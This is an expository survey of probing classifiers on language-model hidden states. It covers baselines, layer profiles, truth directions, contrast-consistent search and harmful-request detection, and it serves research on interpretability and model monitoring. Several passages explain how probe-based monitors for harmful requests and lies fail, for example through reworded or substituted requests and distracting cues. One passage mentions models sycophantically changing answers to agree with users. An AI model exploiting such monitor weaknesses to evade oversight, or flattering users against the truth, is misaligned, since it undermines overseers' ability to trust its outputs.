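One probe's accuracy is hard to interpret even with good baselines. Several probes on the same embeddings can show what an encoder preserves and what it loses, as Conneau and colleagues demonstrated in 2018 with ten tasks for sentence embeddings. Five of the tasks cover sentence length, word content, parse depth, swapped words and replaced words. In the other five, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, whether the object is singular or plural, the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree, and whether two clauses have been swapped.

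The table gives a multilayer probe's accuracy, in percent, on five of the tasks. The embeddings are averages of word vectors or the output of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Embedding | Length | Word content | Top phrases | Subject number | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common class | 20.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 68.1 | 82.1 | 54.2 |
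| LSTM, untrained | 73.3 | 88.8 | 71.8 | 85.8 | 73.3 |
| LSTM, trained to reproduce the sentence | 99.1 | 17.5 | 74.9 | 87.0 | 73.4 |
| LSTM, trained to translate into French | 80.1 | 58.3 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 73.2 |
| LSTM, trained to write the parse tree | 93.3 | 10.3 | 89.6 | 95.1 | 73.2 |

The LSTM trained to reproduce sentences has the best embeddings of those compared for length and nearly the worst for word content, so a researcher who used only one of those probes would badly misjudge it. On replaced words, the LSTM scores about 73% with or without training, so what the probe detects comes from the architecture and the word vectors. The 95.1% for subject number is suspicious because the same automatic parser supplied both the labels and the trees that the LSTM with that score was trained to write. Only about 88% of the labels are correct, so that LSTM has partly learned the parser's mistakes.

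### What has to stay the same

It is fairly safe to compare scores down a column of the table, where the task is the same, but not along a row, where the tasks differ. Subject number looks easier to read from averaged word vectors (82.1%) than top phrases (68.1%), but subject number has two classes and top phrases has 20, so guessing gets 50% on the first and 5% on the second. As a share of the distance from guessing to 100%, the scores are 64% and 66%, which puts top phrases ahead. If the upper limit is instead the estimated share of correct labels (88% for subject number and 84% for top phrases), the scores become 84% and 80%, and subject number is ahead again.

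A probe's accuracy depends on the number of classes, because the correct class has to outscore every other. If each wrong class independently has a 5% chance of beating the correct one, a probe is right 95% of the time with two classes, 70% with eight and 14% with 40, even though the separation between any two classes is the same. Researchers can compare tasks with different numbers of classes by training probes on pairs of classes, or by repeatedly drawing the same number of classes from each task.

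Class balance affects some measures more than others. A probe that detects 99% of positive examples and wrongly flags 1% of negative ones has an F1 score of 0.99 if the classes are equal in size, but 0.66 if only one example in a hundred is positive. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases. The majority-class baseline should also be calculated from the data rather than from the number of classes. Conneau and colleagues describe their classes as balanced, but always guessing the most common of six length bands was right 20.0% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected from perfect balance.

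Changing the amount of training data can reverse a comparison between layers. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, linear classifiers that identified parts of speech from BERT's hidden states did better at later layers when trained on 80% of the data, but worse when trained on 10%. The paper attributes this to later layers separating different uses of the same word while the overall arrangement becomes more tangled. A classifier presumably needs many examples to benefit from the finer distinctions.

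The penalty can favour later layers, because hidden states often grow in size with depth and a probe needs smaller weights when its inputs are larger. Standardising each layer's hidden states, or choosing λ separately for each layer, largely prevents this.

Published results seldom share enough of these conditions. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 probing studies covering 289 tasks and 161 models, and found that only three of the models had results on more than a fifth of the tasks. They then ran linear probes on the last layer of 59 models, using 208 datasets and five random seeds. Scores were typically around 0.3 on tasks with many labels and between 0.6 and 0.9 on two-class tasks.

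Averaging such scores would make little sense, so models are ranked by how often each one beats the others. Among models of up to 220 million parameters, those that read text in both directions won 52% of comparisons, against 21% for those that read from left to right. But a win rate does not show how large the margins were, and it depends on which other models are included. Using only the last layer also penalises models if a probe can extract the information more easily from an earlier layer.

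### Scientific topics in 11 models

Vector length is the hardest condition to hold fixed across models. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, compared abstracts from computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. They took the hidden state at each abstract's last token, at every layer of 11 models. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they looked for a flat surface with all abstracts from one field on one side and all abstracts from the other field on the other. Results for seven of the models, each at its best layer, were:

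| Model | Numbers per vector | Separable pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 15 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 14 | 99.77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 13 | 99.70% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 | 98.70% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 5 | 98.17% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 | 96.68% |

High dimension alone does not explain the perfect separations. By Cover's counting theorem, random labels stop being separable at about two examples per dimension. Each pair has between 31,000 and 40,000 abstracts, which is at least six per dimension even in the largest model. But the paper describes no held-out test for these surfaces, so the accuracies do not show how well the surfaces would classify new abstracts.

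The comparison between models is weaker. With GPT-2, there are 41 to 52 abstracts to separate per dimension, and a pair counts as inseparable if even one abstract falls on the wrong side. An accuracy gap of about 3 points therefore becomes the difference between separating no pairs and separating all 15. Saglam and colleagues may be right that results improve with model size because the high-dimensional spaces are richer. They could test this by projecting every model's vectors onto 768 random directions and repeating the count.

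Separability generally increased towards the last layers, though it zigzagged in the Gemma and Mistral models. Gemma alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text, and the fields were easier to separate after the whole-text layers. Saglam and colleagues suggest that this alternation caused the zigzag, but they did not test this by changing the attention.

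They also masked rare words, using a list of word frequencies in general English, and repeated the test on the last layers of the two models with 15 separable pairs. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a threshold of 10%, while the other pairs remained highly separable up to 50% or 60%. These percentages are positions on a frequency scale, not the share of the text that was masked. In one abstract about machine learning, the 10% threshold masked a single word, "Markovity".

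Saglam and colleagues conclude that the models represent topics through implicit cues such as syntax. The masking does not establish this, because the words left unmasked can be fairly common in English and still much more common in one field than in another. A classifier trained only on the counts of those words would show how much of the separation they explain.

### Genres and letters

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained probes to identify text genres from Mistral 7B's averaged activations. The best scored a macro F1 (the average F1 across classes) of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.71 on another. For the first dataset, Mistral's instruction-tuned version generated the texts, and GPT-4 split them into passages and labelled them using five categories, such as narrative, code and instructions. The second consists of web pages in eight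 categories, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs.

The gap of 27 points has several possible causes. The web categories are more numerous and harder to tell apart, as Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues point out. They are also much less balanced. The largest has 33 times as many pages as the smallest, compared with 4 times as many passages for the generated data. The generated passages also came from only 669 prompts, and the paper's description of the 80/20 split doesn't mention grouping by prompt. If passages from the same generated text ended up in both the training and test sets, the 0.98 is probably too high. On both datasets, probes on the trained Mistral did better than probes on a copy with random weights, and they improved at deeper layers.

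A property can also be easy to detect before the first layer. GPT-J, EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model, receives each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers from a lookup table and is not given its spelling. Two researchers who sign as MW and JB trained 26 linear probes on these vectors, each to detect whether a token contains a particular letter. The probes' F1 scores were close to those of earlier multilayer probes, which ranged from about 0.83 to 0.94. Probes for a token's first letter did even better.

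MW and JB then treated each first-letter probe's weights as a direction, and predicted the letter whose direction had the smallest angle to the token's vector. This was right for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with about 96.7% when they prompted GPT-J to name the first letter. The probes had far more examples to learn from, because they were trained on a large set of labelled tokens and the prompt contained only two examples. MW and JB computed the F1 scores over all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, apparently including those used for training, so these scores may overstate the probes' performance on new tokens.

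### Separability that rises and falls during reasoning

With a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, a flat surface can usually produce any labelling, so a yes-or-no test of separability is useless. Manifold capacity is a graded alternative, in which "manifold" simply means the set of embeddings in one class. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write N* for the smallest number of random directions onto which the embeddings can be projected with the classes still reliably separable. They define the capacity for two classes as

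α = 2 / N*

They calculate N* without doing the projections. Each embedding is multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. If a surface through the origin separates the classes, all the resulting vectors lie on the same side of it. These vectors span a cone, which contains every sum of them with non-negative weights. Then

N* = average of |Π(t)|²

where t is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and Π(t) is the point in the cone closest to t.

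If all the multiplied vectors point the same way, the cone is a single ray, N* is 1/2 and the capacity is 4. If 256 vectors are all perpendicular, each contributes 1/2, so N* is 128 and the capacity is about 0.016. Cover's limit of about two points per dimension also gives 128 for 256 unstructured points. Capacity therefore depends on the number of examples, which has to be the same in every comparison.

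Chun and colleagues applied this measure to Ministral 3 8B as it evaluated nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The model wrote out its working one operation at a time and got every step right in 98% of 256 expressions with 31 operations each. At layer 20, the capacity for an operation's answer rose sharply just before the model wrote that answer, then fell back almost to its baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation required the answer. A linear probe could still read the answer with over 90% accuracy during the next two operations.

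The same pattern appeared when the task was to decide whether applicants described in prose met a list of conditions, such as being at least 40 years old. It also appeared in other models, including one that solved only 78% of the logical expressions.

A probe can find a single direction even if the embeddings barely vary along it, while a few random projections will mostly miss that direction. A low capacity alongside an accurate probe therefore means that the answer accounts for little of the variation between embeddings. Later layers might still use the answer, so the evidence does not establish Chun and colleagues' conclusion that the model retains old answers but makes them ready for use only when needed.

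The first peak also has a simple explanation, which is that the model is about to write "True" or "False" and has to distinguish them. To check whether the same explanation accounts for the second peak, Chun and colleagues had the model write asterisks in place of its working. The capacity for the earlier answers still rose when the model had to use them.

### Why next-word prediction might make properties linear

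A model's output layer gives each word in the vocabulary a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state. To choose reliably between "True" and "False", the model must therefore make the hidden states for the two answers linearly separable. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) extends this reasoning to properties that the model is not about to output as its next word.

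Many classification tasks can be restated as sentence completion. After a film review followed by "This movie is", words such as "good" are more likely if the review is positive, and words such as "boring" if it is negative. A classifier can therefore use a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, with positive weights for "good" and its synonyms and negative weights for "boring" and its synonyms. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if such a classifier would do well with the true probabilities. More exactly, its loss must be at most τ, with no weight larger than B in absolute value. They prove that the same approach with a real model's probabilities has a loss of at most

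τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the model's average prediction loss minus the lowest possible loss. The number γ, which is at most 1, measures how well the training text covers the task's texts. If the task's texts make up 1% of the training text, γ is 0.01.

The proof has three steps:

1. The increase in classification loss is at most the root mean square error in the classifier's scores.
2. The mean squared error on the task's text is at most 1/γ times that on the training text, because in the worst case all of the model's errors fall on the task.
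3. Pinsker's inequality, which relates differences in probabilities to differences in prediction loss, limits the mean squared error on the training text to 2B²ε.

The guarantee is thus tighter for better language models, but it can still be loose. With B = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the square root is 0.28. With γ = 0.01 it is 2.8, which is useless, since a classifier that scores every input zero has a hinge loss (a common loss for linear classifiers) of only 1. The bound also worsens if the informative words are improbable, because the classifier then needs larger weights. Adding a prompt such as "This movie is" makes them more probable.

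The theorem is about next-word probabilities, but a probe receives hidden states. Saunshi and colleagues connect the two through the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the model's next-word probabilities. They prove a similar bound for this average and show that the average is a linear function of the last hidden state if the logarithm of the softmax's denominator is a quadratic function of that state. In GPT-2 the quadratic fits well, but the best linear fit leaves 18% to 39% of the average's squared size unexplained, depending on the dataset.

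Their experiments support the basic idea. A linear classifier given the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words was 82.6% accurate on film reviews and 83.8% on news topics. Accuracy was 87.5% and 90.7% with the hidden states, but only 83.3% and 84.6% with the weighted averages of word vectors, for which they have the stronger proof. The theory therefore does not explain why the hidden states work best. It also does not cover earlier layers, or properties that may have little effect on the next word, such as the exact length of a sentence.

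### The argument from architecture

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer an explanation that could also apply to earlier layers. Attention passes information between tokens by multiplying hidden states by fixed matrices, and the output layer also multiplies hidden states by a fixed matrix. Saurez and colleagues argue that any property transmitted through such a linear connection must occupy the same subspace in every context.

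The theorem from Saurez and colleagues covers a property that occurs in more than one context and that some weighted sum w·h can recover from the hidden state h in every context. Two contexts with the same value of the property may then have the same w·h, in which case any difference between their hidden states is perpendicular to w. The relevant subspace can therefore be the line along w. This is correct, but the definition assumes that the property is linearly decodable, so the theorem does not explain why a model would make fiction or sarcasm linearly decodable. Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument may not apply to how attention selects tokens, because that computation is nonlinear.

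Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using a multilayer network instead of a linear layer as its output layer. That network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. With some random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too. So a model with a nonlinear output layer can solve the task without making the answer linearly decodable. A model with an ordinary output layer has to make it linearly decodable, because that layer is itself a linear probe for the answer.

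They also predicted that the vector for a word such as "France" gives the direction for that property in other texts. To test this, they classified phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" without any training, by comparing them with the vectors of five country names. Accuracy was 83% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. This figure is for the best of the model's many attention heads, so selecting that head inflates it somewhat. For six emotions, accuracy was 52% in Llama 3 8B, but GPT-2 did no better than guessing, at 17%. The vector for a property's name therefore gives its direction for some properties in some models, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

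### Reading a layer profile

A layer profile, which plots a probe's score at each layer, depends on the text as well as the model. In BERT, the manifold capacity for parts of speech falls from layer to layer when the word is visible and rises when it is masked. It also rises for visible words that can belong to at least three parts of speech. Whether parts of speech appear to become easier or harder to separate with depth therefore depends on which of these samples a researcher uses.

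If probes at every layer use the same examples, penalty selection and number of dimensions, a peak in probe score at layer 20 means that this kind of probe can read the property most easily there, for this kind of text. The model may have computed the property much earlier, and layer 20 may only have reduced other variation that interfered with the probe. The property may also have its largest effect on the output at a different layer. Neighbouring layers often score almost the same, so identifying a single best layer requires confidence intervals for the differences between them, computed from the same held-out groups.

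## Checking which property the probe has learned

A probe trained to detect fiction may have learned to detect dialogue instead. In the running example, suppose that 20 of the 40 books are novels, that every passage from a novel contains dialogue, and that no passage from the other books does. The labels for fiction and for dialogue are then the same list of 4,000 zeros and ones. Training uses only that list and the embeddings, so it produces the same probe whether the labels stand for fiction or dialogue, and the probe's accuracy on these passages can't show which property it detects. Any property that matches the label on the available data explains the probe's success equally well, which is known as the identification problem.

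Most of the checks described so far don't show which property a probe has learned. If a probe trained to detect fiction has learned to detect dialogue instead, it can still beat constant guesses, shuffled labels and an untrained model as easily as a probe that has learned fiction. It also does well on a grouped split, because the unseen novels contain dialogue too.

If two properties occur together in the training data and the embeddings encode both, a penalised probe relies mostly on the one that moves the embeddings further. For example, fiction might lie on one axis and dialogue on a perpendicular one, with training passages of fiction with dialogue at (1, 2) and passages with neither at (−1, −2). The smallest weights that separate the two groups by a given margin are proportional to (1, 2). With weights of (1, 2), fiction with dialogue scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, of which dialogue contributes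 4. Fiction without dialogue, at (1, −2), scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe misclassifies it, although another linear probe could identify fiction perfectly from the same vectors.

To find out which property a probe detects, a researcher needs text on which the candidates disagree:

1. List the rival properties that could produce the label, such as dialogue, past tense, personal names and short sentences.
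2. Where possible, choose training data in which the rivals don't correlate with the label, for example by adding interviews and novels' descriptive passages.
3. Test the probe on passages where the label and a rival disagree, and report that score separately.

A probe trained to tell fiction from non-fiction can be tested on fiction without dialogue and non-fiction with dialogue. It will score near 100% if it has learned to detect fiction, and near 0% if it has learned to detect dialogue instead. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the probe may be using both properties or a different one. A transfer test, which uses an entirely different kind of text, breaks many correlations at once, including some the researcher hadn't thought of. But if the probe fails, the researcher still has to find out which correlation it depended on.

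The Othello probes described earlier may have learned who placed each disc rather than who owns it now. The player who placed a disc often still owns it, but later moves can flip it to the other colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on who had played on each square and when, without computing any flips. It identified squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe on the Othello model reached only 74%, so the probe's score is not evidence that the model keeps track of flips. When squares were labelled relative to the player whose turn it was, the classifier reached 81% but the linear probe was nearly perfect, so placement alone can't explain the probe's score.

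### Harmful requests

Developers would like to use probes to detect harmful requests, but a probe that is accurate on familiar data can fail on a new dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine, a linear-type classifier, on the last token's hidden state. The harmful requests came from BeaverTailsEval and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a standard set of instructions. The probe on Google's Gemma 3 4B was 99.6% accurate on held-out requests but 29.5% accurate on another collection, HarmBench. Every HarmBench request is harmful, so the probe missed about 70% of them.

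Across seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, probes with the same training data detected between 10.5% and 30.5% of the HarmBench requests. Probes trained on a different harmful collection, ForbiddenQuestions, detected at most 7.5%. The form of the requests may explain much of this poor performance. Both harmful training collections consist mostly of questions, whereas Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that separated questions from commands would do well in training and then classify most HarmBench requests as harmless. Training probes on harmful and harmless requests of both forms would test this explanation.

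Wang and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned superficial patterns, so they first trained a Naive Bayes classifier only on counts of words and short word sequences. On held-out requests from the training collections, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Wording alone is therefore enough to separate these collections, but this doesn't show that the probe uses the same words.

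Their next experiment is closer to a test on conflicting properties. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless requests. The table gives accuracy for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, a collection of harmful commands. In the last two rows, the correct answer is "harmless".

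| Requests from AdvBench | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmful content replaced | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Harmful content replaced, then reworded | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The middle row is strong evidence that the probes were not detecting harm, since they still flagged about three quarters of the requests after the harmful content had been removed. However, some of the altered requests may still have hinted at the originals, because GPT-4o was instructed to use replacements that resembled the original words. One of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

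The last row does not establish that the probes depend on the phrasing of the requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that they do, since rewording restored their accuracy. But the probes may simply classify anything unfamiliar as harmless, as the HarmBench results suggest. Rewording the harmful requests in the same way and checking whether the probes still classified them as harmful would distinguish the two explanations.

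The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on every collection tested. So the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the failure lies with these probes. But a better probe might still be unable to read the distinction from the same vectors, because the direct question may have prompted a computation that the models don't otherwise perform.

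Even a probe's success on text from a new source can come from wording. Garg trained word-based classifiers to infer a user's age group from conversations in which GPT-3.5 had played the user, then tested them on conversations written by Llama 2. They were 88% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. For socioeconomic status, which had three classes, they were 90% accurate. On the two sources combined, such classifiers did about as well as published probes at inferring age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A probe's transfer result therefore needs to be compared with that of a word-based classifier trained on the same source and tested on the same target.

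### True and false statements

The most closely studied dispute of this kind is about truth. If a language model represented the truth of every statement along one direction, a probe could in principle detect when the model produced something it represented as false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue that sufficiently large models have such a direction, at least for simple facts. They used statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." For most models, they took the hidden state at the full stop as the statement's embedding. Besides logistic regression, they used a probe whose weights are the mean embedding of the true statements minus the mean embedding of the false ones.

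Levinstein and Herrmann had objected in 2023 that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest how this can happen. A model may represent how closely a city and a country are associated, and in simple statements association and truth coincide:

| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Poland | No | No |
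| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Poland | Yes | No |

A probe trained on only the first two rows can't distinguish truth from association. If it uses association, it gets both of the other rows wrong. With all four rows in the training set, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to use another property. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other datasets.

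Number comparisons show the same problem with wording alone. Garg's word-based classifier was 99% accurate on statements of the form "x is larger than y", presumably because a statement that starts with a high number is usually true. It was 0% accurate on "x is smaller than y", where the same cue gives the wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark's probe did almost as badly on this transfer with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, at 7% accuracy, and reached 55% with the 70-billion-parameter model. After training on both kinds of comparison, the probes on both models were 97% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

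Those Spanish statements leave one alternative to truth, which is that the probe has learned how probable the text is. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a statement about a Spanish word correlates at 0.95 with the statement's log probability, so a probe for probable text would also do well. Negating the Spanish statements reverses the correlation, to −0.89. Similarly, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is still France, which makes the statement false. Yet probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96% and 99% accurate on the negated Spanish statements in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance at separating true from false statements on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable.

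The larger models therefore contain a direction that tracks the truth of simple statements better than association, wording or probability does. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that this direction could instead track one of two properties suggested by Levinstein and Herrmann, namely whether a statement is commonly believed or whether it is easy to verify. Uncontroversial facts have both properties, so tests on them cannot distinguish either one from truth. Doing so would require statements such as popular misconceptions, for which the model has learned the correct answer.

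Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why next-word prediction might produce such a direction. In their artificial training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what follows. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. The direction in a large model may have other origins.

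### Where truth probes transfer

Part of the disagreement over negation comes from the choice of layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. This matches the prediction in the table above for a probe that uses association. The probes from the middle layers worked on negated statements too.

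Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that reverses with negation and how much lay along one that does not. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7 and about 33% each at layer 12, and the direction unaffected by negation dominated in later layers. An earlier study by Bürger and colleagues had looked only at layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. By this account, that layer was midway through a shift from the first direction to the second. A researcher who kept the first layer with near-perfect accuracy would have chosen a probe that reverses true and false for negated statements.

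*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the type of probe, and tests this on Llama models of increasing capability. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes to a statement and weaker transfer to harder question-answering tasks. But it counts any AUROC above chance level (0.5) as successful transfer, so a probe that mixed truth with association would pass as long as truth had slightly more influence.

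Transfer is worse when the model has to compute whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and equations with up to three operations. Probes trained and tested on these tasks became accurate only in later layers, and directions trained on simple facts were much less reliable on these tasks. The model may compute the answer only after the probed layer, or not at all, in which case even a perfect truth probe would fail at that layer.

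Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more widely on Llama 3.3 70B. They built sets of statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophancy, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user. Probes on the base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, detected sycophancy better, but their AUROC was still only 0.74.

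The probes also scored about 0.55 on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues reversed the labels for these statements, so a true statement counted as a lie because it defied the instruction. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 on this test and a probe for whether a statement fits the instruction should score near 1, so the actual score fits neither property. A probe trained on these statements and tested on the five kinds of truth scored 0.28, which suggests it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

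A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on single datasets often miss it. In one sense it does, because one set of weights works everywhere. But those weights need not correspond to one property. Suppose that each kind of truth has its own direction, u₁, u₂ and so on, all perpendicular, and that each varies only in its own dataset. The sum

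w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K

then classifies every dataset perfectly, although the model has K separate properties. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility themselves. The good transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence for a shared property, since each of those probes worked on datasets that had no part in its training. For sycophancy, the corresponding test is to train on everything else, and there the probes mostly fail.

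*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. It found little transfer between most pairs of tasks, and mostly large angles between the probes' directions. This doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark, because a model can represent the truth of "Paris is in France" without representing whether it is about to make a mistake. The result does suggest that a probe trained on one or two tasks is unlikely to work as a general error detector. Low transfer alone doesn't prove that the tasks have no shared property, because unrelated features that are constant in the training data can make a probe fail on other data.

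### Searching for truth without labels

All these probes need statements that someone has labelled true or false. That is a problem if a model represents the truth of statements that people can't check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding the direction without labels, using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

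CCS writes out each yes-or-no question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model turns each text into an embedding. The two texts differ in their last word, a large but useless difference, and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" embeddings from each "Yes" embedding, and does the same with the "No" embeddings. It also rescales the embeddings.

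A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second part penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and for two probabilities of 0.5 it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The prediction for the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example this is 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

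A probe that detects truth and one that detects falsehood can have the same loss, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test data. They describe how this choice could be made without labels, but they used labels for it when reporting their accuracies, which therefore can't fall below 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets of questions, reviews and news topics, the results were:

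| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with the threshold set to give equal numbers of each answer | 67.2% |
| Largest direction of variation in the differences between paired embeddings | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with correct labels | 83.7% |

CCS did better than asking the model, and a probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews, for example, averaged 71.8% across datasets. But principal component analysis (PCA), shown in the third row, was only about 1 point worse than CCS, even though it does not require probabilities to be consistent. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the paired texts and little from the loss.

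Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them questions with wrong answers. Most models were unaffected. For UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since they report that examples with correct answers had a similar effect on the models. This weakens the case that the wrong answers misled UnifiedQA while its knowledge survived, as the figures seem to show.

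### Any property can satisfy the loss

The case for CCS depends on few other properties being as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can be. Take any property h, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters, with h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it does not. Now let

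p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first part of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second part is zero too. The prediction is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. A probe that answers "yes" to every question with an odd number of letters therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. A second theorem shows that, after a small correction to make the loss symmetrical, any CCS probe can be changed to predict any other property without changing its loss.

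The proof shows that such functions exist, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training will find them, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. A consistent probe must give opposite answers to the two texts in a pair, so it can't use h alone, which is the same for both. Write s = 1 for the "Yes" text and s = −1 for the "No" text, and let h now be 1 or −1. The probe needs a direction that encodes the product s × h. Truth is also a product, of s and the correct answer, because a text is true when its last word matches that answer. CCS looks for a prominent product of this kind, and its loss doesn't favor the correct answer over other features such as h.

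Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training finds in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Without these words, PCA, k-means and CCS were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the words were added, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means predicted the random word instead, and so did many CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

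A more natural distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether two words in the prompt match, such as Alice's "positive" and the "positive" at the end. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat Alice's opinion emphatically to get an equally clear result.

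In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting other texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't give her opinion of the text being classified. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. This is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to read a model's knowledge, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts. Representing what different people would believe would help a model predict the text they write.

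*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses prominent distractions by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. In the "Banana" group, h is always 1, so s × h is just s, and subtracting the group's means for "Yes" and "No" removes it. The same step works in the "Shed" group, where h is also constant. This method works only if the distraction separates the groups. If the groups coincided with the correct answers, normalising them separately would remove the information about truth.

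### Many directions or one?

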